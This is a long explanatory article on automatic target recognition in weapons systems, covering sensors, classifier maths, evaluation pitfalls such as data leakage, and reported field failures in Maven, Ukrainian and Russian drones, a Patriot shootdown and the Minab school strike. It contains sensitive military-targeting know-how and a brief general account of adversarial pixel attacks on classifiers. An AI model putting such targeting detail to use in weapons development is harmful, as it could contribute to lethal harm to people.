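# Why automatic target recognition fails when combat differs from its training data

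## What target recognition software does and what distribution shift means

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that detects objects of military interest in sensor data and assigns each one a class, such as "tank" or, more narrowly, "T-72". The data may come from a camera, thermal imager or radar on anything from a small drone to a satellite. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) lists the usual military reasons for wanting ATR: better intelligence, less collateral damage, fewer attacks on friendly forces, and platforms that can operate on their own.

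Modern ATR relies on neural networks that engineers train on labeled images. Most of these images come from peacetime collections or simulation. In war, the vehicles, ground, weather and sometimes the sensor are different, so a network with excellent test scores can make errors at a rate nobody measured beforehand. Statisticians call the cause distribution shift, which means that the data a model processes in use differ statistically from its training data.

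### From the sensor to the person who acts

A single radar image may cover several square kilometres of countryside and contain only a few vehicles. Nearly all of the image is clutter, the field's word for everything that is not a target, such as grass, trees, roads and buildings. An elaborate classifier run over every patch would use most of its computing time on grass, so the classical design works as a series of filters. Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, proposed that design for radar in 1993, according to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

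The first filter, prescreening, quickly discards obvious background and keeps regions of interest. A typical prescreener compares each pixel's brightness with that of its surroundings and keeps the pixels that stand out by more than a threshold. The threshold adjusts to the local clutter so that the rate of false alarms stays roughly constant. The next stage, discrimination, analyzes each region more closely, rejects natural objects such as a bright clump of trees, and passes on a small cut-out image, which radar engineers call a chip. The classifier then assigns the chip a category or a specific vehicle model. According to *Target detection in synthetic aperture radar imagery* (2018), each stage processes less data than the one before but uses more complex computation. A vehicle missed in prescreening never reaches the classifier.

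Software for cameras and thermal imagers follows the same logic with fewer steps. *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (Safaei, VS and colleagues, 2022) divides it into detection, where a procedure that needs little computation proposes candidate regions from motion or by removing clutter, and classification. Many current object detectors do both jobs in one network. Either way, the software must determine where the object is and what it is, and *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) stresses that both must remain accurate when conditions change.

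The software outputs a box around part of the image, a class name and a confidence score between 0 and 1. An operator might see "tank 0.86" drawn over a video feed. The output can also go straight into other software. The US National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the Air Force, gives the example of an object detector inside a larger targeting system that supports a weapons platform. Having a person check the output gives some protection, but perhaps less than one would hope, because people have difficulty verifying a classifier's result from class scores alone, according to *Deep Learning for End-to-End Automatic Target Recognition from Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2018).

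### What the three kinds of sensor record

An electro-optical (EO) camera records the visible light that a scene reflects. Its images capture outline, colour, texture and painted markings, but they also change with the sun's position and the shadows it casts. In Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf's comparison of sensors, visible-light images depend on illumination and are no use at night. The camera is passive, meaning it emits nothing that could reveal its position. A vehicle also looks different in a flat image depending on its pose, so a recognition system needs many views of each type.

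Thermal infrared (IR) imagers record the radiation that objects give off because they are warm, mostly at wavelengths of about 3 to 5 or 8 to 12 micrometres. The camera maker FLIR's *IR Imaging Radiometry Handbook* describes the image from a calibrated camera as a two-dimensional grid of radiation measurements. A vehicle's image therefore depends on what the vehicle has been doing as well as on its shape. A tank that has just driven ten kilometres has a hot engine deck and warm running gear, but after a night under the trees it may barely stand out from the ground. Thermal imagers are also passive and work in the dark.

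Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out microwaves and builds an image of the ground from echoes gathered along the sensor's flight path. It works day or night and through cloud, but because the sensor transmits, its emissions can reveal it. The brightness of each pixel shows the strength of the returning signal. The Alaska Satellite Facility's introductory guide, *SAR*, gives the rule of thumb that calm water and other smooth surfaces look black because they reflect the beam away, while rough surfaces look bright. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points, called scattering centres, where corners and flat plates reflect the signal back to the sensor. The whole image is also covered in speckle, a graininess inherent in SAR. NASA's *What is SAR* lists the look angle among the main parameters that affect the returned signal. Tall objects can appear to lean towards the sensor (layover)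 or hide the ground behind them (shadow). Zhou and colleagues write that even a small change in viewing direction may alter which scattering centres dominate. Turning a tank by a few degrees can therefore change its radar image in ways that rotating the old image would not reproduce.

### How a network learns to tell vehicles apart

Suppose a network has to sort chips into three classes: tank, infantry fighting vehicle and truck. It takes in the pixel values, passes them through many layers of arithmetic governed by adjustable numbers called weights, and ends with one raw score per class. These scores can be any size, positive or negative. A function called the softmax turns them into confidence scores. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all:

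confidence in class i = exp(oᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(oⱼ), where oᵢ is the raw score of class i.

Say the raw scores for one chip are 4.0 for tank, 2.0 for infantry fighting vehicle and 0.5 for truck. Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1.6, which add up to 63.6. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives 0.858, 0.116 and 0.026, so the software reports "tank" with 86% confidence.

Training starts from chips with known labels. For each chip, the training program computes a loss, which measures how wrong the answer was. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, which for a single label is the negative logarithm of the confidence given to the true class. For the chip given 0.858 confidence of being a tank, the loss is 0.15 if it does show a tank and 3.65 if it shows a truck. The program then works out how each weight contributed to the loss and adjusts all the weights to reduce it. The textbook *Dive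 into Deep Learning* (2021) shows that the slope of the loss with respect to each raw score is the confidence minus the truth, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. If the chip shows a tank, the slope is 0.858 − 1 = −0.142 for the tank score and +0.116 and +0.026 for the other two, so the update raises the tank score and lowers the others.

Repeated over the whole training set, this drives down the average loss over n labelled images, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where f is the network, xᵢ an image, yᵢ its label and ℓ the loss. Because the loss is an average, rare conditions have little effect on training, and conditions missing from the training set have none. If one training image in a thousand shows a vehicle in snow, a network can get every one of those wrong and lose only a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

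### What the test scores count

A low loss on the training images is weak evidence that a network will recognize new ones, since a large network can fit even randomly assigned labels. Engineers therefore hold back some labelled images and score the trained network on those. Several scores are common, and the same software can do well on one and badly on another.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 candidate regions, 20 contain a vehicle and 980 contain only clutter. The software flags 18 of the vehicle regions and 30 of the clutter regions. Its detection rate, the share of real targets that it finds, is 18/20, or 90%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of clutter regions that it flags, is 30/980, or about 3%. Its precision, the share of alarms that are real, is 18/48, so more than six alarms in ten are false. Its accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 968/1,000, or 96.8%. Software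 that never flagged anything would have a higher accuracy, 98%, because it would be right about all 980 clutter regions.

In papers on classification alone, accuracy usually means the share of chips (images cropped around a vehicle) that the software assigns to the correct class. Because the vehicles have already been found, this score leaves out any that a detector would have missed.

Mean average precision (mAP) combines an object detector's precision and detection rate into one score. A detection counts as correct if its class is right and the predicted box overlaps the true one enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and a common minimum is 0.5. Lowering the confidence threshold for reporting a detection finds more of the real targets but usually produces more false alarms. Average precision is the precision for one class averaged over the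 resulting range of detection rates, and mAP is the mean over all classes, on a scale from 0 to 100. A stricter version also averages over ten minimum overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95, so two mAP figures are comparable only if both use the same version.

### When a test score carries over to the field

If a finished network is tested on held-out images drawn independently from the same distribution as the images it will process in the field, its error rate on the test set is an unbiased estimate of its error rate in use. The standard deviation of that estimate is at most √(0.25/n), where n is the number of test images. *Dive into Deep Learning* calculates that 10,000 test images put the estimate within one percentage point of the true rate with about 95% confidence, and that a more cautious bound requires about 15,000.

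All of this holds only if the test images come from the same distribution as the images the software will process in combat. If they don't, the 10,000 images give a very precise measurement of performance on the wrong population, and collecting ten times as many does not help.

Let x be an image and y its true class, and let p_S(x, y) be the distribution that supplied the training data (the source) and p_T(x, y) the distribution in the field (the target). Distribution shift means that p_S(x, y) ≠ p_T(x, y). Dealing with a shift requires some assumption about which part of the distribution has changed. In the textbook's extreme case, the images stay the same but every label flips, so that all cats are now dogs, and no method could detect or correct for the change from the images alone. *SHIFT15M* (2021), which introduces a dataset of fashion images built to contain distribution shifts, gives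 the standard definitions, which also apply to vehicles.

**Known classes change their appearance.** In covariate shift, the distribution of images, p(x), changes, but the correct label for a given image, p(y | x), does not. For example, crews weld a cage over the turret of a T-72 and mud covers the hull. An analyst would still call it a T-72, but images like this were rare or absent in training. If they were rare, the standard remedy is to weight each training image by p_T(x)/p_S(x), the ratio of its probability in the field to its probability in training. If they were absent, p_S(x) is zero for those images, so the ratio is undefined, and the training set contains no caged turrets to reweight.

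**Class frequencies change.** In label shift, p(y) changes while p(x | y), the way each class looks, does not. Suppose half of the training chips show tanks and half show trucks, and the network gives a blurred chip an 80% chance of showing a tank, which is correct for that mixture. On a supply road with nine trucks to every tank, the odds that the same chip shows a tank fall from 4:1 to 4:9, a 31% chance, but the network still outputs 80%. Detection also becomes less reliable when vehicles are rarer. If the earlier example had 2 vehicles per 1,000 regions instead of 20, with the same detection and false-alarm rates, only about one alarm in eighteen would be real. Engineers can correct for label shift if they can estimate the new frequencies from the software's output, but this works only if every class in the field was also in the training set.

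**New classes turn up.** A class has p_S(y) = 0 but p_T(y) > 0. It might be a vehicle type that the enemy had never shown before or that nobody thought to photograph.

A network with an ordinary softmax cannot report this because it is a closed-set classifier, a model that must assign every input to one of its training classes. Its confidences always add up to 1 across the known classes, so it cannot assign any confidence to "none of these". *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) makes this point about radar classifiers.

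If the three-class network is given a self-propelled howitzer, which has tracks and a long gun, it might match no class well and produce raw scores of 1.0 for tank, −1.0 for infantry fighting vehicle and −2.5 for truck. Each score is 3 lower than before. Because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores, the confidences are again 0.858, 0.116 and 0.026, and the operator again reads "tank", 86%. Even if all three scores were equal, each class would get a third, and software that reports only the top class would still name one. Safaei and colleagues describe how closed-set classifiers in general put unknown objects into known classes with high confidence.

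Adding a class called "other" helps the software handle the unknown objects its designers thought to include, but *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) points out that nobody can train on all possible unknown objects. Researchers have also tried setting a minimum confidence score and using separate detectors for unfamiliar inputs. How well these methods work has to be tested by experiment.

Textbooks also describe concept shift, where the meaning of a label changes. If the classes were "friendly" and "hostile", a captured T-72 would change class even if its image stayed the same. Classes defined by vehicle type mostly avoid this problem, which is one good reason to prefer them.

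In real wars, these shifts occur together. A new front can change the types of vehicles, their proportions and the terrain behind them all at once. Radar benchmarks have long included a mild form of this problem. Under standard operating conditions, the test images closely resemble the training images, while under extended operating conditions they differ in a stated way, such as viewing angle or vehicle version. Zhou and colleagues report that models trained under the standard conditions often do worse under the extended ones, and they suspect that the models rely on correlations peculiar to one dataset.

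### Natural shift and deliberate attack

Recognition software can also fail because somebody has attacked it. In the best-known form of attack, the attacker computes how the loss depends on each pixel of an image, then changes the pixels to raise the loss while keeping the model's weights fixed. The change can be too small for a person to notice. The attacker needs access to the model or a good substitute for it. The success of such an attack is a poor guide to how well the same model would work in fog.

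Natural shift happens without an attacker. The National Academies mention heavy rain, dirt on the sensor, slow changes in the landscape and updates to the sensor's software. Most wartime changes to vehicles are also natural shift. Crews weld on cages to stop drones, and any effect on a classifier is incidental. Camouflage is harder to categorize. The National Academies list it among physical attacks on AI systems, and it is meant to deceive, but a net hung to fool human eyes was not designed against a particular neural network. It affects the software as natural shift does, by giving a familiar vehicle an unfamiliar appearance, and any army that expects to fight will encounter it.

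## Recorded failures in trials and in war

Little is publicly known about how ATR performs outside the laboratory. The evidence comes from a general's remarks, one reporter's long investigation of an American programme, a Ukrainian manufacturer's comment, and inquiries into a few strikes that killed civilians or friendly airmen. In some of those strikes, it is doubtful that recognition software failed.

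### The Air Force missile test

In 2021 Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described a test in which an experimental target recognition program had to find surface-to-surface missiles. Defense One reported his account in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program performed well on data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was accurate on the new data "maybe about 25 percent of the time", yet it was confident that it was right 90% of the time.

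Simpson was more worried by the program's confidence than by its accuracy. An operator who sees "90%" confidence on the screen has no reason to switch off a program that is right only a quarter of the time. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, gives a similar but more general explanation, that software becomes brittle when its training data contain too many images from one vantage point and too few from others.

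The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles changed together. A steeper angle changes what a sensor records of a missile, but Simpson's account doesn't show how much of the drop came from the angle. It also doesn't define either number. "25 percent" could mean that the program found a quarter of the missiles or that a quarter of its detections were real. "90 percent" could be its average confidence score or the share of its answers that it treated as near certain. Defense One's report doesn't give the number of test images or an exact score for the easier condition.

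A small sample alone is unlikely to explain a gap this wide. If the program had been right 90% of the time, the chance of its getting at most one of four independent test images right would have been 4 × 0.9 × 0.1³ + 0.1⁴ = 0.0037, or about 1 in 270. Even a test this small could therefore have shown that something was badly wrong, though it could not have distinguished an accuracy of 25% from one of 40%.

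Later retellings have made the test sound more like combat than it was. In 2026 Air Force Times wrote that the software had scored 25% "in real conditions". Defense One described an experimental program that was given data from a second sensor, and did not report that the test took place in a war.

### Project Maven's accuracy figures

The most widely quoted accuracy figures for ATR in war come from Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme. The programme began in 2017 with software that detected objects in drone video. Palantir later built the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite, drone and radar data with other intelligence and helps soldiers choose targets and request strikes.

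Special operators in Somalia found the project's first algorithms useless and disconnected them, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of a book on the project by Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. Manson conducted hundreds of interviews for the book. The operators later found some use for the software, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen, but more than half of its detections were wrong. According to another review of the book, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), the software labelled clouds as flying school buses in Somalia, and in Afghanistan it mistook rocks for buildings and trees for people.

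The most widely quoted figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg article by Manson, which reported that human analysts correctly identified a tank 84% of the time. Maven did so about 60% of the time, and 30% or less in snow. Some later accounts broaden these claims. Air Force Times applies the 60% to "objects" in general and the figure of under 30% to any bad weather or poor visibility. It also calls the numbers Pentagon data. They probably did come from the Pentagon, but it has not released a public test report to accompany them. Manson told Tech Policy Press, in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that in about 2023 she visited the 18th Airborne Corps, the Army formation that did most to develop the system for targeting, and received an unclassified demonstration before her article appeared.

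In an interview with The Wire China, Manson said that the Maven team had struggled to measure accuracy, partly because it had no baseline for human performance. The team also argued that comparing the software with people was unfair, since the software could search far more territory than any person and pass what it found to someone for checking. The 84% figure may describe analysts who had one image and plenty of time, which is an easier job than scanning a whole province. The press accounts don't report how long the analysts had or whether they saw the same images as the software.

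Manson's newer figures show larger falls. Once the algorithms worked well enough in desert conditions, the military tried them in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. Accuracy, which *Point, click, destroy* puts at 70% in Afghanistan, fell to 30% or lower. Manson told The Wire China that detection scores in Ukraine fell to between 10% and 30% before the suppliers retrained the algorithms.

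These results are not all independent. Manson reported both the 2024 figures and the later ones, and both reviews draw on her book. The Ukrainian range may include the measurement behind the 2024 figure for snow. Her account is detailed, and much of it is unflattering to the people who gave it to her, which is a reason to believe it. But if one of her sources misremembered a percentage, every article that repeats it is also wrong.

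The percentage of tanks found also leaves out false alarms. *Point, click, destroy* reports that long after Maven reached Ukraine, it was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre. Suppose an area of 10 by 10 kilometres contains 50 tanks. If the software finds 60% of them, it reports 30 real tanks and 1,000 false ones, so an analyst has to check about 34 detections for each real tank. If it finds 30%, the analyst has to check about 68. The detection rates and the false-alarm figure may come from different versions of the software and different kinds of imagery, so the example shows only roughly how much checking people had to do.

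### Maven in Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was Maven's first large conventional war. Its algorithms had been trained on data from other places. Manson told The Wire China that they could not recognize tanks and that they also failed on objects in snow, which hides much of what distinguishes a vehicle from the ground. They also could not tell intact tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off, so commanders could not use them for battle damage assessment, which establishes whether a strike has destroyed its target.

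The military redirected satellites and collected more images, including some of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv. Detection scores began to recover after retraining. Manson says only that this took time and gives no figure for the recovered scores. The delay matters because an army that wants software to speed up its targeting wants it most in the opening days of a war.

Maven was still useful. Kraus writes that by May 2022 the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently sending Ukraine "points of interest", a euphemism for the locations of possible targets. On some days it sent 70 with Maven's help, and on its busiest day 267.

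Those counts describe the output of a whole organization that included people and drew on several kinds of intelligence. They don't show how many of the 267 locations held a real target or how many vehicles the software missed. People approved the detections before anyone acted on them, sometimes very quickly. One officer used the words "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions.

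The same corps also experienced a milder failure. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, draws on interviews with soldiers and contractors and on a visit to an exercise. Soldiers recalled noticing that an algorithm performed worse as the weather shifted. It still worked, but they asked the developers to improve it across different conditions, and the developers did. The study gives no figures for the decline or the improvement. The anecdote shows that experienced users can sometimes notice a decline themselves, at least when they can compare the output with what they know is there.

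Maven's performance at sea is harder to judge. In 2023 the US military began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels, and it has since shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that can recognize a Chinese destroyer. Manson says that accuracy is still lower than anyone would want, though she gives no percentage, and that a drop of spray on a boat's only camera can interrupt tracking. The 2026 accounts also do not update the comparison between 60% and 84%, and Air Force Times was still using the old figures in the present tense. Those figures may well be out of date, since developers have had more than two years to change the software, but no public source shows by how much.

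### Camouflage at the front

The Ukrainian company Aero Center builds semi-autonomous drones and deploys them against Russian forces. In the spring of 2026, its director, Ihor Matviyuk, said in Air Force Times that automatic targeting "allows us to capture less than half of the targets, not more" because the targets "are all still camouflaged".

This may be a detection rate below 50%, but "capture" in drone warfare can also mean that the software locks onto an object the operator has already pointed out. Failing to hold a lock is a different fault from failing to notice a vehicle. Matviyuk did not say how many targets the estimate covered, how the company established which ones the software had missed, or whether they were vehicles, guns or people. A company can count only the missed targets that somebody eventually found, so the true rate could be lower still.

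Matviyuk's remark still deserves some weight, because manufacturers rarely volunteer that their technology misses most targets. But his company leaves the final decision to strike with a human operator, which he presents as a way to protect civilians. A low figure for automatic targeting supports that policy, so he was not speaking entirely against his own interest. He also said he expected the technology to work in "massive offensive operations, where targets are not camouflaged".

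Camouflage is an unfamiliar condition only because training images tend to show vehicles parked in the open. If Matviyuk is right, his software handles targets badly when they are camouflaged, as they ordinarily are at the front.

### The drone strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded beside a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city close to the front line. It killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men aged 41 and 48. In August The New York Times published an investigation of the strike, based on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators, who had concluded that no human was steering the drone or choosing the exact object it would hit.

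Meduza's *NYT: A fully autonomous Russian AI drone* (2026) reports that the drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones carried cameras but had no antennas for communicating with an operator. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules inside them, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars and can run image recognition software. The module in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, and Ukrainian experts said they could view its stored images of terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course. They said its code also showed which kinds of objects the drone had learned to recognize and attack, apparently including propane tanks.

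The code is the important part of this evidence, but outsiders have not been able to examine it. *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, pointed out that missing antennas would not by themselves prove that the drone chose its own target, because it might have been following a programmed route. The Times reporters saw and photographed the modules in two other drones, which had failed to explode, but their article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed three people. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, said that if the findings hold, this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with this kind of self-targeting AI killing civilians.

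If the findings hold, they show that software selected the target within an area people had chosen, but not that it misidentified anything. According to The Insider, the operators directed the drone to a specific gas station, and the software then picked an object there. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before reaching its target. Rzeczpospolita reports that it hit a wall.

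A drone can recognize a propane tank correctly and still fly into a wall on the way to it, which would be a failure of navigation or obstacle avoidance. The software may also have mistaken something on the building for a tank and steered towards it, but none of these accounts offers evidence that it did. Showing a recognition error would require the drone's video or a log of what the software detected and where. People would have been in danger even if everything had worked, because the operators had sent an explosive drone to a civilian gas station, apparently with software that looks for tanks of flammable gas.

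### A Tornado classified as a missile

Systems without neural networks have also misidentified targets, and the official inquiry into one such case is public. Just before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq War, a US Army Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters.

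The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of the Royal Air Force's Board of Inquiry. Patriot identified hostile missiles by comparing an object's flight profile and other characteristics with stored criteria. One characteristic was the lack of a reply to an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and the Tornado's flight profile met them when it began its descent towards the airfield. The board concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

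The Tornado did not respond to the IFF signal. The board thought a power failure was the most likely reason, and found that some such failures might give the aircrew no warning. The Patriot battery could send encrypted IFF signals but had not loaded the codes for an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft were using. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. They had about one minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The board judged that if they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

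The British and American accounts differ in emphasis. US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the aircraft's IFF equipment (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British defence minister Ivor Caplin told Parliament that no single cause was to blame, and listed the wide classification criteria and weak rules of engagement alongside the IFF failure (Caplin, 2004). A working IFF reply would have prevented the engagement, but tighter criteria might have prevented it too.

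Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) treats the shootdown as a precedent for errors by neural networks. The parallel is good in one respect, since the system was prepared for threats from all over the world but operated next to a busy friendly airfield, where the objects overhead were quite different. But the board could examine the system's criteria and identify which were too broad. A neural network has no written criterion for "anti-radiation missile", only a large number of weights, so investigators would have to test it on many inputs to work out why it had produced its output.

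The board also had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage, and witness statements from both countries. No public case involving trained image recognition has had an inquiry of that quality.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. At least 168 people died, according to UN and Iranian officials cited by Air Force Times, and more than 100 of them were under 12. The US military was using the Maven Smart System in the campaign, and more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school as a target.

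Reports of the investigation point to old records. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had been inside the compound until a wall separated the two between 2013 and 2016. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarizes findings by the Los Angeles Times and the New York Times that an intelligence analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, using a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry, and the imagery in use was seven years old.

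On this account, the missile went where its planners sent it. The reports don't describe a perception failure, in which software would have classified a current image of the school as a military building. Given a seven-year-old image, even the best recognition software could only identify what stood there seven years ago. Maven also contained a language model, Anthropic's Claude, which ranked targets by importance, a task that doesn't involve examining the buildings.

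Former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame. Matviyuk, who had no inside knowledge, also thought that it was a strike on given coordinates. This explanation is not final, because members of Congress were still waiting for an official account when Air Force Times published its report. For now, the case is best classed as a database error, but it will need another look if the Pentagon releases evidence that image recognition played some part. Recognition software might have helped, since some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automated comparison with public map services could flag such discrepancies for people to review.

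### Secrecy and interested witnesses

The secrecy around these systems makes any count of failures unreliable. Project Maven's budget is classified, and the project has been exempt from reporters' freedom of information requests since shortly after its dispute with Google's employees in 2018, according to Kraus. Probasco left out the details of the Maven Smart System and its use because the system was still operational. The military has good reason for secrecy, since an enemy who knew that a system failed on tanks with damaged turrets, or on one kind of camouflage net, could exploit that weakness.

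Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that a fully autonomous drone without a radio link may leave no video or operator's log. If such a drone attacks a tractor and destroys itself, investigators may never learn how its software classified the tractor.

Successes reach the public more easily, often through people who sell the systems. The same article describes a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy that ten Ukrainian drones cut their communications near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers without human approval. *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) identifies him as the chief executive of Aero Center. He made the claim at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy in London, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. Aero Center's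 director says that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets. Both statements could be true, because a report of soldiers killed doesn't include those the drones flew past.

Some of the evidence for Maven also comes from people with a stake in it. Maven's team tested the software on video from a planned drone strike in which a shepherd had walked into view. According to *Point, click, destroy*, an analyst had taken 40 seconds to notice him, and the software took less than a second. The result is impressive and there is no particular reason to doubt it, but the team chose a video in which it already knew that a person had been missed, and nobody has said how the software did on other videos. Kraus, who admires Manson's book, allows that readers might wonder whether Manson's sources sometimes gave her a curated view.

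Recorded failures can also overstate the problem. Simpson was making a point about training data, and a fall in accuracy to 25% illustrates it better than a fall to 75% would have. His test and the worst of Maven's scores are therefore not reliable measures of how much accuracy recognition software typically loses in new conditions.

These statements can support a more modest claim, that performance sometimes falls sharply, including in software that had worked well elsewhere. Simpson wanted the Air Force to keep developing AI for target detection, and the people who described Maven's failures to Manson included some who had built and used it. They had little to gain by inventing failures. Their accounts are much weaker evidence of what caused the failures. In Ukraine, the vehicles, ground, snow and battle damage all differed from the training images in the same few weeks, and the published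 figures don't separate their effects.

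## Scarce peacetime data and the test scores it produces

Simpson blamed the failure of his missile-finding program on its training data. Better data are hard to collect in peacetime, and the shortage harms testing as well as training. Engineers usually draw their test images from the same small collection as their training images, so software can score well without being able to recognize vehicles in images from any other source.

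### Why military images are few and alike

Developers of driverless cars can record more data when they run short, because pedestrians and streetlights are everywhere. Chinese and Russian surface-to-air missiles are much harder to photograph, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An army may have a few enemy vehicles that it captured, bought or borrowed from an ally, but none of the newest type. Satellites and drones produce plenty of overhead imagery, while other views are scarce because they were of little use on the battlefield. Simpson's program had the opposite gap, since it failed on the overhead view. Even a huge archive may hold very few images of a particular missile from a particular angle.

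Secrecy reduces the supply further. *Ready, Fire, Aim* (2025), by Browne, Harp and two other US Air Force officers, describes much of the military's air combat data as classified, fragmented, unlabelled or out of date. It also cites a 2019 report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that the military kept much of its data in inaccessible formats. Air combat is also rare. The last two documented American kills of crewed fighters were in 1999 and 2017. The officers conclude that nobody can produce a complete set of air combat training data in peacetime. Data on ground vehicles is easier to collect, because photographers can keep a tank on a range for as long as they need. But no peacetime collection can include modifications that the enemy hasn't invented yet.

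Moving tanks, reserving a test range and flying the sensor are expensive, but another thousand frames cost almost nothing once the aircraft is overhead. A team can easily collect tens of thousands of frames of only a handful of vehicles, all on the same ground and in the same week's weather. If that week was in July, the training set contains no frost, and the National Academies warn that a model trained on such data will not be accurate in below-freezing weather.

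### What 10,000 frames are worth

Suppose a team records 10,000 frames of five vehicles, 2,000 of each. Two frames of the same vehicle share its paint, its dents and usually its surroundings, so a network that gets one right will probably get the other right too. The correlation between the results on two such frames, r, is 0 if knowing one result doesn't help predict the other, and 1 if the two always agree.

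If all n frames were independent, the variance of the measured accuracy would be σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single result. Correlation increases it. Each result has a covariance of rσ² with the results on the other m − 1 frames of the same vehicle, so the variance grows to (σ²/n)(1 + (m − 1)r). The effective sample size is the number of independent frames that would give the same variance:

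n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

With n = 10,000, m = 2,000 and r = 0.5, the equivalent number of independent images is 10,000/1,000.5, or about 10. The standard deviation of the measured accuracy can then be as high as √(0.25/10), or about 16 percentage points, compared with half a point for 10,000 independent images.

Filming the same vehicles for longer barely increases the effective sample size, which can't exceed the number of vehicles divided by r, the correlation between frames of the same vehicle. Doubling the number of frames of the same five vehicles still gives an effective sample size of about 10. Fifty vehicles with 20 frames each would give about 95, from a tenth as many images.

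The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and the real value depends on how the team filmed. At 0.1 the 10,000 frames count as about 50, and at 0.9 as fewer than six. The formula describes only the precision of an average, and a network can learn other things from the frames. Two thousand frames from all around a tank help a network recognize its side and rear, but they don't show how one tank of that type differs from the next.

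The calculation also overstates the evidence because it treats the five vehicles as a fair sample of those the software will have to recognize, even though all five stood on the same range. If results from the same site have a correlation of 0.5, the five vehicles count as only about two independent examples for judging how the software will do at other sites.

### How a random split inflates the score

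Engineers commonly assign images at random, perhaps 80% to training and 20% to testing. This works well for photographs of unrelated objects but not for video, because a camera recording 30 frames a second captures almost the same picture many times in a row. For a test frame in the middle of a clip, the chance that at least one of its two neighbours is in the training set is 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, so nearly every test frame has a near-copy among the training frames. A program that merely stored the training frames and looked up the closest match would score almost perfectly. Engineers call this overlap leakage, and deleting exact duplicates doesn't remove it, since neighbouring frames usually differ by at least a few pixels.

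The cure is to keep all the frames from one source on the same side of the split. What counts as a source depends on what the engineers want to find out:

- Holding out whole vehicles tests whether a network trained on four tanks recognizes a fifth. This needs at least two vehicles of every type. With a single T-72 in the collection, nobody can tell whether the network has learned the type or the dents on one hull.
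- Holding out a site tests the software on unfamiliar ground, and can expose a network that relies on the background.
- Holding out the latest dates tests whether the software still works after the season, the weather or the sensor has changed.

A model that scores well on held-out vehicles may still score poorly at a new site, because the held-out vehicles were filmed on the same range as the training vehicles, against the same grass. Stricter splits usually lower the score. They also make it less certain, because holding out each of five vehicles in turn gives only five results to average. An engineer who reports 75%, give or take 15 points, will look worse than one who reports 98% from a random split of the same frames, though the 75% figure is far more useful to an army.

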